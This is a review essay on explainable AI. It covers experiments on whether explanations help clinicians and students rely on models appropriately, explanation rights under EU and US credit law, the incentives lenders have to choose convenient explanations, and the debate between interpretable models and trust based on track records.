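Doctors know much more about their task than these participants did, and should be better placed to judge an explanation. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that names features dermatologists already use, such as grey patterns, and outlines where they are on the skin. They asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The clinicians' accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 66.2% without help, 72.3% with predictions and 73.2% with explained predictions. The gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant. With explanations, the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%. They also agreed with the system slightly more often, including when it was wrong,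 where agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%, although this rise could be chance.

A year later, much the same team found a gain in accuracy (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*). They tested 76 dermatologists on 16 images each, and accuracy rose from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations. It improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The researchers suggest several possible reasons for the different result: the new system was more accurate, it showed only its most confident explanation instead of all of them, and participants no longer had to rate their trust and confidence along the way.

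The dermatologists always saw the explanations in the second round, on the same images as in the first, so some or all of the gain of 2.8 percentage points may have come from the second look. The researchers reply that doctors rarely remember medical images, but a second look might help even someone who doesn't remember the first. For a similar reason, Haag excluded experiments in which the same people worked with and without explanations. The gain is less than half an image per dermatologist. A control group that saw the unexplained predictions twice would show how much of it came from the explanations.

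An explanation ought to be most useful when a model has a systematic fault, but neither experiment was designed around such a model. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, JAMA, 2023) covers this case. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without a model, they were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when heat maps accompanied its predictions. Deliberately biased predictions, for instance from a model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference was not significant, so the explanations did little to protect clinicians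 from the biased models.

The most favourable result for explanations comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI help. The others received output from GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five likeliest diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

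| Format | How often the model's top diagnosis was right | Radiologists' gain over no aid | How often they followed a wrong top diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the text that came with the wrong diagnosis was correct. Step-by-step reasoning also beat the diagnosis alone by 7.2 points. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the diagnosis alone, so the figures give little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's errors. The reasoning looks much better than the list of five, which may have discouraged radiologists from considering anything not on it.

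Part of the gain over the bare diagnosis came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made it right more often. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for this statistically. But when they kept only the cases in which all formats were equally right or equally wrong, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, which was not a significant difference. That comparison leaves out many cases, so it can't rule out a benefit. The written reasoning may also not reflect how the model reached its diagnosis.

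All four experiments used images or written cases. Ud Din and colleagues found only one study that gave clinicians predictions with explanations during live clinical work. The 45 emergency physicians in that study received accurate predictions with heat maps and did not change their diagnoses.

### Explanations that are cheap to check

For an explanation to help someone decide when to rely on a model, it has to look different when the model is wrong. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and its explanations convince the user in 90% of cases, whether or not the prediction is correct. After a convincing explanation, the chance that the prediction is correct is still 80%, and any extra confidence is a mistake. Now suppose the explanations convince her in 90% of the correct cases but only 30% of the wrong ones. A convincing explanation then raises the chance to

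$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3} \approx 92\%$$

and an unconvincing one lowers it to about 36%, so she would do well to reject the prediction.

A third experiment by Cohen and colleagues seems to have met this condition. They gave 80 students logical-reasoning questions from the US law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right and four wrong. Students who saw only the answers scored 48.5%, less than the 60% they would have scored by copying the model. Those who also read its reasoning scored 72.5%. They accepted more of the correct answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and corrected more of the wrong ones, though still fewer than half (47.5% against 27.5%).

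Explanations may have worked here and not on the visual puzzles because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. Finding the way through a maze takes minutes, but checking a route that someone has drawn takes seconds, because it is easy to see where the route crosses a wall. Logic questions are somewhat similar, because the text contains everything needed to test each step of an argument. A heat map on a visual puzzle shows where the model was sensitive, but the student still has to work out the rule. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, people had no way to check the answer. They could agree that a student who works five hours a week ought to pass, but couldn't confirm from the profile that he did.

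The reviews offer some support for this account. Raees and Papangelis report that explanations that set out a deduction improved appropriate reliance, while explanations based on features or similar examples had no effect. They also report that people over-rely less when a correct answer is worth more to them, as the account predicts. But each entry in their list rests on only a few experiments. Cohen's puzzles and logic questions also differed in the models and explanations used, so the difference in results may not be due to the type of task. On the same logic questions, students who read explanations written by human experts scored only 55.5%, although a written argument should be about as easy to check whoever wrote it.

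If explanations help because people can check them, experts should gain more than beginners, since they can quickly see whether a lesion has the grey patterns the explanation describes. In the 2024 melanoma experiment, clinicians with more experience of examining skin lesions under magnification gained slightly more from explanations. The 2025 experiment found no such relation, but it measured experience in years rather than by how often participants examined lesions this way.

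### Thinking before seeing the answer

Another approach is to change when and how people see the prediction. Cognitive forcing makes users think before they can accept a system's answer, for example by requiring them to give their own answer first. Raees and Papangelis list it among the methods that improved appropriate reliance, along with asking for a second opinion. The two studies in Ud Din's review in which clinicians became safer also went beyond ordinary explanations. One system deliberately added friction to the decision, and the other presented opposing arguments. However, showing several possibilities doesn't always help, since the list of five diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow a wrong one.

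Thinking first has a drawback, because people become attached to their own answers. In Cohen's first experiment, the students always gave an answer before seeing the model's. When the two differed, the least confident students adopted the model's answer 82% of the time, and the most confident only 36%. The students had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time, yet their final answers were right about 49% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors who had not yet formed a hypothesis but hardly helped those who had.

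A design that reduces over-reliance may increase under-reliance, and which does more harm depends on how good the model is compared with its users. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, whether or not they had its help. On those 20 cases, the radiologists would have made fewer mistakes by accepting all its diagnoses. A hospital could make that a rule only if it knew the model would do as well on its own patients, which it cannot learn from any explanation of a single diagnosis.

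## What explanation is owed to the person a prediction concerns?

Unlike a doctor who distrusts a model's diagnosis, an applicant who is refused a loan because of a model's prediction can't ignore it, and she usually has no way to test the model. Whether an explanation helps her depends on what she wants to do about the refusal.

Suppose a bank gives each applicant one point for every $100 of monthly income. It subtracts one point for every $100 of monthly payments on other debts and two points for each late payment. It lends to anyone with at least 20 points. One applicant earns $2,800 a month, pays $600 a month on other debts and has two late payments. She gets 28 − 6 − 4 = 18 points, and the bank turns her down. It tells her that she would have got the loan with another $200 of monthly income.

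Suppose one of the late payments on her record belongs to someone else with the same name. With a correct record she would have had 20 points, and the bank should have lent to her under its own rule. The counterfactual explanation about the $200 is true whether her record is right or wrong, so it shows what would have changed the decision but not whether the decision was justified.

### Recourse, contestation and compliance

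The applicant may want to know how to succeed next time, which researchers call recourse, or she may want to contest the refusal. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish the two by whether she believes she would have repaid the loan. An applicant seeking recourse accepts that she probably would not have repaid, and wants to change both that fact and the decision. If she contests the refusal, she believes that she would have repaid and wants the bank's decision to match the facts as they are.

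For recourse, the explanation has to name changes that she can make and that would make her more likely to repay. If she moves a debt into her husband's name, her score rises, but the household owes as much as before. The advice must also hold when she applies again. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, generated counterfactuals for a typical person in a dataset of German loan applicants. Fewer than half of those that worked for one model also worked for a second model of about the same accuracy. If the bank replaces its model while the applicant is looking for a better-paid job, the extra $200 may no longer be enough.

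To contest the refusal, she needs evidence against it, such as the false entry in her record, and advice on earning more doesn't give her that.

She may also accept the refusal but want to see that the bank followed the rules, for instance that it did not use her race. No explanation of a single case can show this, because finding out whether the bank treats applicants alike requires comparing many of them. She might even ask why late payments should count against anyone. A perfectly faithful account of the calculation would not include that justification. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that explanations for people in her position should include such justifications, partly because they influence whether people accept or contest a decision.

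### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. Article 22 lets a company make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to a copy of her data and, for these decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

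For years, scholars disagreed about whether these provisions amounted to a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that they do. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the score the agency disclosed to her indicated very good credit.

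An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result. The Court of Justice instead held that she is entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a formula nor a description of every step meets this standard. The agency must also explain any difference between the score it disclosed and the one behind the refusal. If it believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see.

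An explanation therefore has to be faithful and understandable, which is a sensible standard. But the Court added that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The bank's statement about the $200 does this for one item of data, but it would not help the applicant contest her refusal, and the Court considers helping people contest decisions the main purpose of an explanation. She would find the false late payment by asking for a copy of her data, which is the other right in Article 15.

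Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. It covers significant decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. Unlike the GDPR's rules, it does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it can apply when a loan officer makes the final decision.

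It is less clear when people can use this right. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, which therefore formally applies already. But it did postpone the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no system falls under Article 86 until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. An applicant whom a bank refuses today has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

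### Notices of refused credit in the United States

US law is narrower, but more specific about what the lender must provide. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses a consumer credit must state the principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that her score was too low isn't enough. However, the regulation's official commentary allows a notice to name a factor, such as "length of residence", without saying how or why it counted against her. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles her to a free copy and lets her dispute errors in it.

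A notice that lists "late payments" would give the applicant a reason to check her record. It would be less useful for recourse, because it omits how many points she was short and how else she could gain them.

### Opposed interests

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, in which everyone wants the same thing from an explanation, from adversarial ones. A company that builds a skin cancer detector and the doctors who use it both want to find its mistakes. A bank that has refused a loan knows that the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal, so it has an incentive to give one that she can't challenge. Their argument goes on as follows:

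1. An explanation helps the applicant to contest the decision or do better next time only if it is correct.
2. For a complicated model, there is no single correct explanation of a decision. There are many defensible ones, which depend on the method, its settings, the cases used for comparison and the model itself.
3. The bank makes all of these choices.
4. So it can pick an explanation that suits its interests, and an outsider has no objective grounds for calling a different one more correct.

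The bank in the example can do this without a complicated model. The applicant was two points short, so she would have got the loan with $200 more income, $200 less in debt payments or one fewer late payment. All three statements are true, but only the last would lead her to the error in her record, and a bank that wants to avoid a dispute has a reason to choose one of the others. Real models allow far more choice. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every person in the German data, which describe each applicant by 20 features.

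The same freedom exists under US law. The commentary on Regulation B doesn't prescribe a method for selecting the principal reasons. It accepts a comparison of the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just qualified, and also a comparison with the average for all applicants. Suppose the averages are these:

| Factor | This applicant | People who only just qualified | All applicants |
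|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 28 | 27 | 34 |
| Other debts | −6 | −5 | −6 |
| Late payments | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| Total | 18 | 20 | 26 |

Compared with people who only just qualified, she loses most on late payments and nothing on income, but compared with all applicants, she loses most on income. For a rule like this one, these differences are also her Shapley values with the two groups as baselines, so using that more advanced method would still require the bank to choose which group to compare her with.

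Even when the explanation method is fixed, the bank can influence the explanation by choosing the model. On a medical dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations sometimes differed considerably even for patients who received the same prediction from both. A provider can also deliberately make explanations misleading in ways the recipient is unlikely to notice.

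Bordt and colleagues describe lenders' incentives and opportunities but don't show how often lenders act on them. Their argument also applies less to recourse than to contesting a decision. A bank earns money from people who repay, so it has some interest in telling applicants how to become good customers, but much less in helping them prove that it made a mistake.

### What regulators could require

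Regulators could limit this freedom by prescribing the explanation method, its settings and the comparison group. For the bank's rule, they could simply require the bank to report the points for every factor. These requirements would make it harder for the bank to select convenient reasons, but it would still choose the model. Regulators would also have to decide whether the explanation is mainly for recourse or for contesting decisions, because no single format is best for both.

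They could also give an independent examiner access to the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can run the model on cases she chooses should ignore the bank's explanations and test its decisions directly, for instance by comparing how it treats different groups. This is the best way to find out whether the bank follows the rules. But it wouldn't have helped the applicant with the false late payment, because the model correctly handled the data it received. Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations are useless once someone can query the model. That may be true for the examiner, but the applicant still has to learn which of her data to check.

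Bordt and colleagues also considered giving the examiner the source code and the training data. She could then retrain the system and run many more tests, but she still couldn't say which of several defensible explanations was correct. Thoroughly examining a system built by a large team might also take more staff than a regulator has.

A stricter rule would require the bank to use an interpretable model. If the bank had to show the applicant the line 28 − 6 − 4 = 18 and what each number stood for, she could spot the error herself. Bordt and colleagues expect that large parts of their criticism would not apply to such models, though in 2022 they knew of no research testing interpretable models where the parties' interests conflict. Günther and colleagues conjecture that only an already simple model can have useful explanations for everyone it makes predictions about. If they are right, a law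 guaranteeing every applicant a useful explanation also limits how complicated the model may be.

### Grounds for overturning a decision

Even an honest explanation may not give the applicant grounds to contest the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision normatively correct if it fits the facts, as when the bank lends to someone who will repay. They call it epistemically correct if it fits the true probability of repayment for people with the applicant's features, given the risk the bank has chosen to accept. An applicant can hold the bank to either standard without disputing its policy.

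They prove that counterfactuals, LIME and anchors can't establish either kind of mistake in her own case, even when combined with sound intuitions about credit. Suppose a counterfactual describes someone almost identical to her whom the bank would accept, and that two people so alike deserve the same decision. Then the bank is wrong about one of them, but the other person may be the one it should have refused. A LIME explanation might show that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances. That odd result would suggest that the model's probabilities are off somewhere near her, but her refusal could still be right. Most models make mistakes somewhere, so this gives the bank little reason to change its decision.

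They propose three other kinds of evidence. The simplest is proof that a feature value is wrong. If the applicant proves that the late payment wasn't hers, the bank can run its model again. If the model now approves her, the bank would have to question its own model to uphold the refusal. They suggest letting applicants run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs to find out which errors matter.

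The applicant may also have relevant evidence that the model doesn't use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues show that ideal predictions based on more information never lead to more mistakes on average. But in practice, a loan officer has to judge how much the contract matters, and applicants will send only evidence in their favour. A bank that took all such evidence at face value might well make more mistakes than before.

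The third kind of evidence is disagreement among near-optimal models, which fit the same data almost equally well. If a share *q* of the models that the bank could equally well have trained would approve her, then

$$\Pr(\text{a randomly chosen one is wrong about her}) \;\ge\; \min(q,\, 1-q)$$

For example, suppose 30 out of 100 such models approve her and 70 refuse her. At least 30 of the models are wrong, whichever decision is correct. The disagreement shows that the refusal depended partly on arbitrary choices in training, but not that the refusal was wrong. Models will often disagree to some extent about people close to the threshold. The disagreement seems a better reason for a person to review the case than for the bank to reverse its decision.

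Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR arguably already gives people a right to all this evidence. The case is clearest for wrong feature values, because Article 15 expressly provides for a copy of the data. The right to express a point of view also fits submitting new evidence. For disagreement between models, they rely partly on a recital (a passage in the regulation's introduction) about minimising errors. But the Court of Justice spoke of the procedure "actually applied", and the bank never applied the other models to anyone.

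## Must a model be understood to be trusted?

A bank that scores applicants by adding up a few points doesn't need to explain the score separately, because anyone can follow the calculation. Many lenders, hospitals and courts use a black box, a model that is either too complicated for a person to follow or kept secret by its owner. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that a doctor can have good reason to believe a model's output without understanding the model, if there is evidence that the model is reliable.

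### What interpretable models look like

One of Rudin's examples is a table of points for estimating whether someone released from prison will be arrested again within three years:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two prior arrests | 1 |
| A longer record of prior arrests | 1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

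A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9%, 0 means 26.9%, 1 means 50.0%, 2 means 73.1%, 3 means 88.1% and 4 means 95.3%. A 22-year-old man with one prior arrest, under a local ordinance, gets one point for the arrest and one for his age, so his risk is 73.1%. At 25 he would have only the point for the arrest, and his risk would be 50.0%.

Another example is a short list of rules, which predicts arrest within two years:

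1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

For the same man, the list predicts no arrest. The two results cover different periods, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a judge can see why they differ. The table gives a point for his age whatever his record, while the list uses his age only if he has at least two prior offences.

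Both models look like something a person might have written, but computer programs derived them from data. The program behind the rule list searches for the model *f* that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)\neq y_i\big] + \lambda\cdot \mathrm{size}(f)$$

The first term is the share of training cases that the model gets wrong, and the size is the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. The search is hard because the number of possible lists is enormous, but the program took less than a minute to find the best one for the Broward County, Florida, data used to build this list.

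Additive models, like the one for pneumonia patients, are more flexible than plain linear models because they have a separate curve for each feature. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives age as an example. In a linear model, the score has to rise or fall with age at a constant rate. The risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, which a curve can show.

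### The case for interpretable models

Rudin's argument in 2018 goes roughly as follows:

1. A separate explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful. If it were, it would be equivalent to the model, and we could use it instead.
2. If an explanation is wrong for one case in ten and we can't tell which, we can trust neither the explanation nor the model.
3. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so the explanation is faithful.
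4. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or income, an interpretable model is often about as accurate as a black box.
5. Interpretable models take more work to build, but in high-stakes decisions this costs less than a flawed model would.
6. So high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models.

The first premise is true of explanations that try to imitate the whole model, but not of narrower statements. "With another $200 you would have got the loan" can be exactly right without replacing the bank's model. But narrow statements often reveal little about the model's other predictions, so restricting the premise to exclude them weakens the argument only slightly.

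Rudin also points to COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. It doesn't consider the seriousness of the current crime, and some judges may not know this. They would see such an omission at once in the points table. COMPAS also needs more than 130 items of information about each person. If each item has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. Defendants could check the five items in the points table themselves.

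Rudin proposes that the law forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only make organisations that introduce a black box report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The weaker rule seems easier to defend, because it doesn't depend on whether interpretable models can match the accuracy of black boxes.

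### Near-optimal models

One might expect an interpretable model to be less accurate, since it is chosen from a much smaller range of models. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, explain why it often need not be. For a class of models *F*, they define the near-optimal models as

$$R(F,\theta) = \{f \in F : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta\}$$

Here *L̂* is the error on the training data, *f̂* is the model with the lowest error, and θ is the extra error we will accept. If the best model is wrong 30% of the time and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 31% of the time. This set is also called the Rashomon set, after the film in which four people give different accounts of the same crimes.

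Suppose 500 simple models are scattered among the complicated ones as if someone had drawn them at random. If a share *r* of all the models is near-optimal, the chance that at least one simple model is near-optimal is

$$1-(1-r)^{500}$$

This probability is about 99% if *r* is 1%, but only 39% if *r* is 0.1%, so a larger near-optimal set is more likely to contain a simple model. Semenova and colleagues admit that random scattering is artificial, and they also prove a version without it. That version assumes that every near-optimal complicated model has a simple model within some small distance of it, and that similar models have similar errors. If the near-optimal set is large enough to hold several separate balls of models, each ball contains a different simple model.

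Noise in the data helps make the set large. Two people with identical records may behave differently after release, so no model can predict them both correctly, and many models are about equally good. Image labels have little of this noise, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin therefore expects simple models to do well on noisy problems such as reoffending and much less well on images and language. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several very different training methods to judge whether a near-optimal set is large. If they all reach similar accuracy, it is probably worth searching for a simple model.

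A model is "simple" in these theorems if it belongs to a smaller class of models, but a person may still be unable to read it. For example, a decision tree can approximate a smooth function by dividing its inputs into boxes and giving each box a constant value. In one standard result that Semenova and colleagues cite, halving the guaranteed error with *d* features takes 2<sup>*d*</sup> times as many boxes. With 20 features, that is about a million times as many. The theorems are a good reason to look for a readable model, but they don't guarantee that one exists.

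Near-optimal models can disagree about a particular person, so a hospital that replaces a black box with an equally accurate points table may make mistakes about different patients.

### What accuracy do interpretable models give up?

On the Broward County data, the short rule list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct and false predictions. This suggests that courts don't need a secret tool. But it is weak evidence about what the best machine-learned black boxes could add, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it.

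A 2018 credit-scoring competition was a better test. It asked entrants to build a black box that predicted who would default, and then to explain it. Interpretable models did just as well as the black boxes, and an additive model won a prize. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that a single decision tree also matched the black boxes on these data. Its AUC was 0.790, meaning that for a randomly chosen pair of borrowers, one who defaulted and one who repaid, the tree gives the defaulter the higher risk 79% of the time.

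Reading a model can also improve the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the performance of different methods on the same data differed by at most 1%. Larger gains came from reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and starting again. Comparing methods on a fixed data set does not measure this advantage.

More recent comparisons cover many data sets and have mixed results. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the explainable boosting machine, a modern additive model, had the best average rank on 40 data sets, just ahead of LightGBM, a popular black box that combines many decision trees. On the 24 real data sets, the explainable boosting machine had an average AUC of 0.9080, and LightGBM had 0.9094. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation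 Models* (2026) found that a version of the additive model outranked XGBoost, another tree-based black box, on a collection of regression problems, which involve predicting a number.

*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for data in tables, was less favourable to the additive model. It rates methods with Elo scores, which depend on how often one method beats another. The additive model scored 1292 and LightGBM 1532, so LightGBM should win on about four data sets out of five. Elo counts a narrow win as much as a large one, which may explain part of the conflict with the other results. But the additive model also did worse on a measure that takes the size of the gap into account. On average, the best method for each data set would reduce the additive model's error by 14.4% and LightGBM's by 8.3%.

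The best black boxes have since improved. Tabular foundation models are neural networks that developers train in advance on many tables and then apply to new ones. A leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), published in November, compares 99 methods on the same benchmark. One of these models, Kumo-Tabular, won about 95% of its comparisons with other methods. Its error would have been only 4.4% lower on average if it had matched the best method on every data set. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) places another such model fourth among 109 entries. These newer models have overtaken the leaders of 2025, so the gap between readable models and the best ones has probably widened. In 2025, Rudin wrote that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems, because they can't. The new results cast doubt on this as a general claim about tables, though the gap may still be close to zero on the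 noisiest ones.

The choice of interpretable model also matters. *XNNTab* (2025) reports a data set on which logistic regression scored 0.476, a decision tree 0.844 and XGBoost 0.942, using a measure that weighs every class equally, with a maximum of 1. Additive models do worse when the outcome depends on many features in combination, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. For classification, they found no stable ranking and no reliable way to predict the best method from a data set's properties. The poor accuracy of one interpretable model therefore does not show that a black box is necessary.

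A table of points makes no sense for images, because a single pixel has no meaning of its own. Rudin describes a neural network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It adds up the similarities to reach its answer and is about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was built from. A user can see which two heads the model matched but not why it scored them as similar, because a network still calculates the similarities. This model is easier to follow than an ordinary network, but much harder than five lines of points.

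### Can people use what they see?

People may not notice a model's mistakes even if the model is readable. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) tested this in experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used either two or eight features. Some could see the model's weight for each feature, while others saw only its predictions.

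People who could see inside the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, people who could see inside it were worse at noticing and correcting the mistake. The researchers think these people were probably overloaded with information.

This is a serious problem if doctors are expected to catch errors by glancing at a readable model while treating a patient, but less so if people check the model before it is used. The researchers who found the asthma rule had medical knowledge and plenty of time, and they were examining the model as a whole, while the participants in the apartment experiments had to judge one case after another. Reading a model may well be more useful for deciding whether to use it than for deciding whether to believe a particular prediction.

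### The case for relying on a track record

Durán and Jongsma start from the same difficulty as Rudin but reach a different conclusion:

1. Nobody can follow the steps by which a black box reaches its output.
2. A second program that is supposed to reveal those steps is just as hard to check, so using one only moves the problem.
3. A person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time.
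4. Evidence from outside a model can show that it is such a process.
5. So a doctor can be justified in believing a black box's results.

They call this view computational reliabilism. The evidence includes tests against known answers and real observations, checks that the results don't depend on arbitrary modelling choices, a history of successes and failures in use, and expert judgement.

The second premise is a good objection to post-hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to a points table, which needs no second program. Durán and Jongsma reply that interpretable models might defeat the purpose of using AI. Such models would do so only where they are much less accurate, which depends on the task. Durán and Jongsma also say that transparency is necessary for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency.

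Medicine supports the third premise. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues note that many doctors don't know the details of a drug's trials either. They trust the drug because regulators approved it and other experts keep examining it. For diagnosis, Babic and colleagues would accept a more accurate black box and ask for well-designed clinical trials instead of explanations. Some critics call a preference for interpretable models in medicine a "lethal prejudice", because less accurate models miss more illnesses. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against this charge.

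The comparison with drugs also shows how much evidence the reliability view demands. Babic and colleagues point out that most medical AI devices up to 2021 had reached the US market through a route that requires a device to be substantially equivalent to an existing one but usually doesn't require a clinical trial. A doctor who trusts such a device as she trusts an approved drug is assuming that it went through tests that may never have taken place.

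They also make an exception for decisions about scarce treatment. If a model estimates kidney damage to decide who gets one of a few dialysis machines, they would use an interpretable model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because patients should be able to know the rules in advance. Understanding the model is necessary here for fairness, so evidence of its accuracy is not a substitute.

### Shift, rare cases and responsibility

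A model that has been reliable at one hospital may not be reliable at another. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge this, citing the cancer-treatment recommendation system Watson for Oncology, which was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. Rudin describes a neural network for X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared in some images and indicated the type of equipment. Further tests on similar X-rays from the same hospitals might never have exposed its reliance on the word.

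A defender of the reliability view can fairly reply that tests at other hospitals might have revealed the problem, but such tests reveal only the problems that occur where they are run. The asthma rule is a harder case, because every test on past records would have confirmed it, and the shift would have come only from using the model. A clinical trial in which doctors acted on the predictions could have revealed the fault, but only by sending some patients with asthma home. The researchers found it by reading the rule, which put no one at risk.

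Rare cases are a problem because a model can be right most of the time and still be wrong about every patient of a certain kind. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 10,000 patients, of whom 30 have a rare disease, and the model is right about all 30. The hospital can then be 95% confident only that the model's error rate for that disease is below about 9.5%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, it would need 299 such patients and no mistakes.

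People can sometimes spot a bad prediction from a readable model without data on similar cases. The rule list predicts arrest for every man aged 18 to 20. If a 19-year-old man has been completely paralysed in an accident, a judge can see that the list doesn't take this into account and can ignore its prediction. With a black box, she wouldn't know whether the prediction already reflected the accident. But she still needs data to find out whether the list is right about 19-year-old men in general.

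Durán and Jongsma argue that doctors are already responsible for how they use machines they don't fully understand, such as MRI scanners. They also separate believing a prediction from acting on it. If a reliable model warns that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection, one doctor might give antibiotics immediately, while another might wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both want to keep the baby safe, and each can be held responsible for her choice even though she doesn't know how the model works.

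This seems right about the doctor's own decision, but it doesn't settle who should answer for an error in the model. If a prediction is wrong, the doctor can say that she used a well-tested device for its intended purpose, but she can't say what went wrong or whether it will happen to the next patient. Rudin adds that the company selling a model may lose nothing when a person spends years in prison because of a mistake in a score. With a readable model, an investigator can at least find out whether the fault lay in the data someone entered, in the rules, or in the decision to follow them.

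### Evidence about a single case

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, defends a stronger version of the reliability view. Shen holds that understanding a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it, and that people instead need to be able to run it whenever they like and see how it behaves. Shen also observes that each user cares about a different range of cases, centred on those most relevant to her, which for a patient are people like her.

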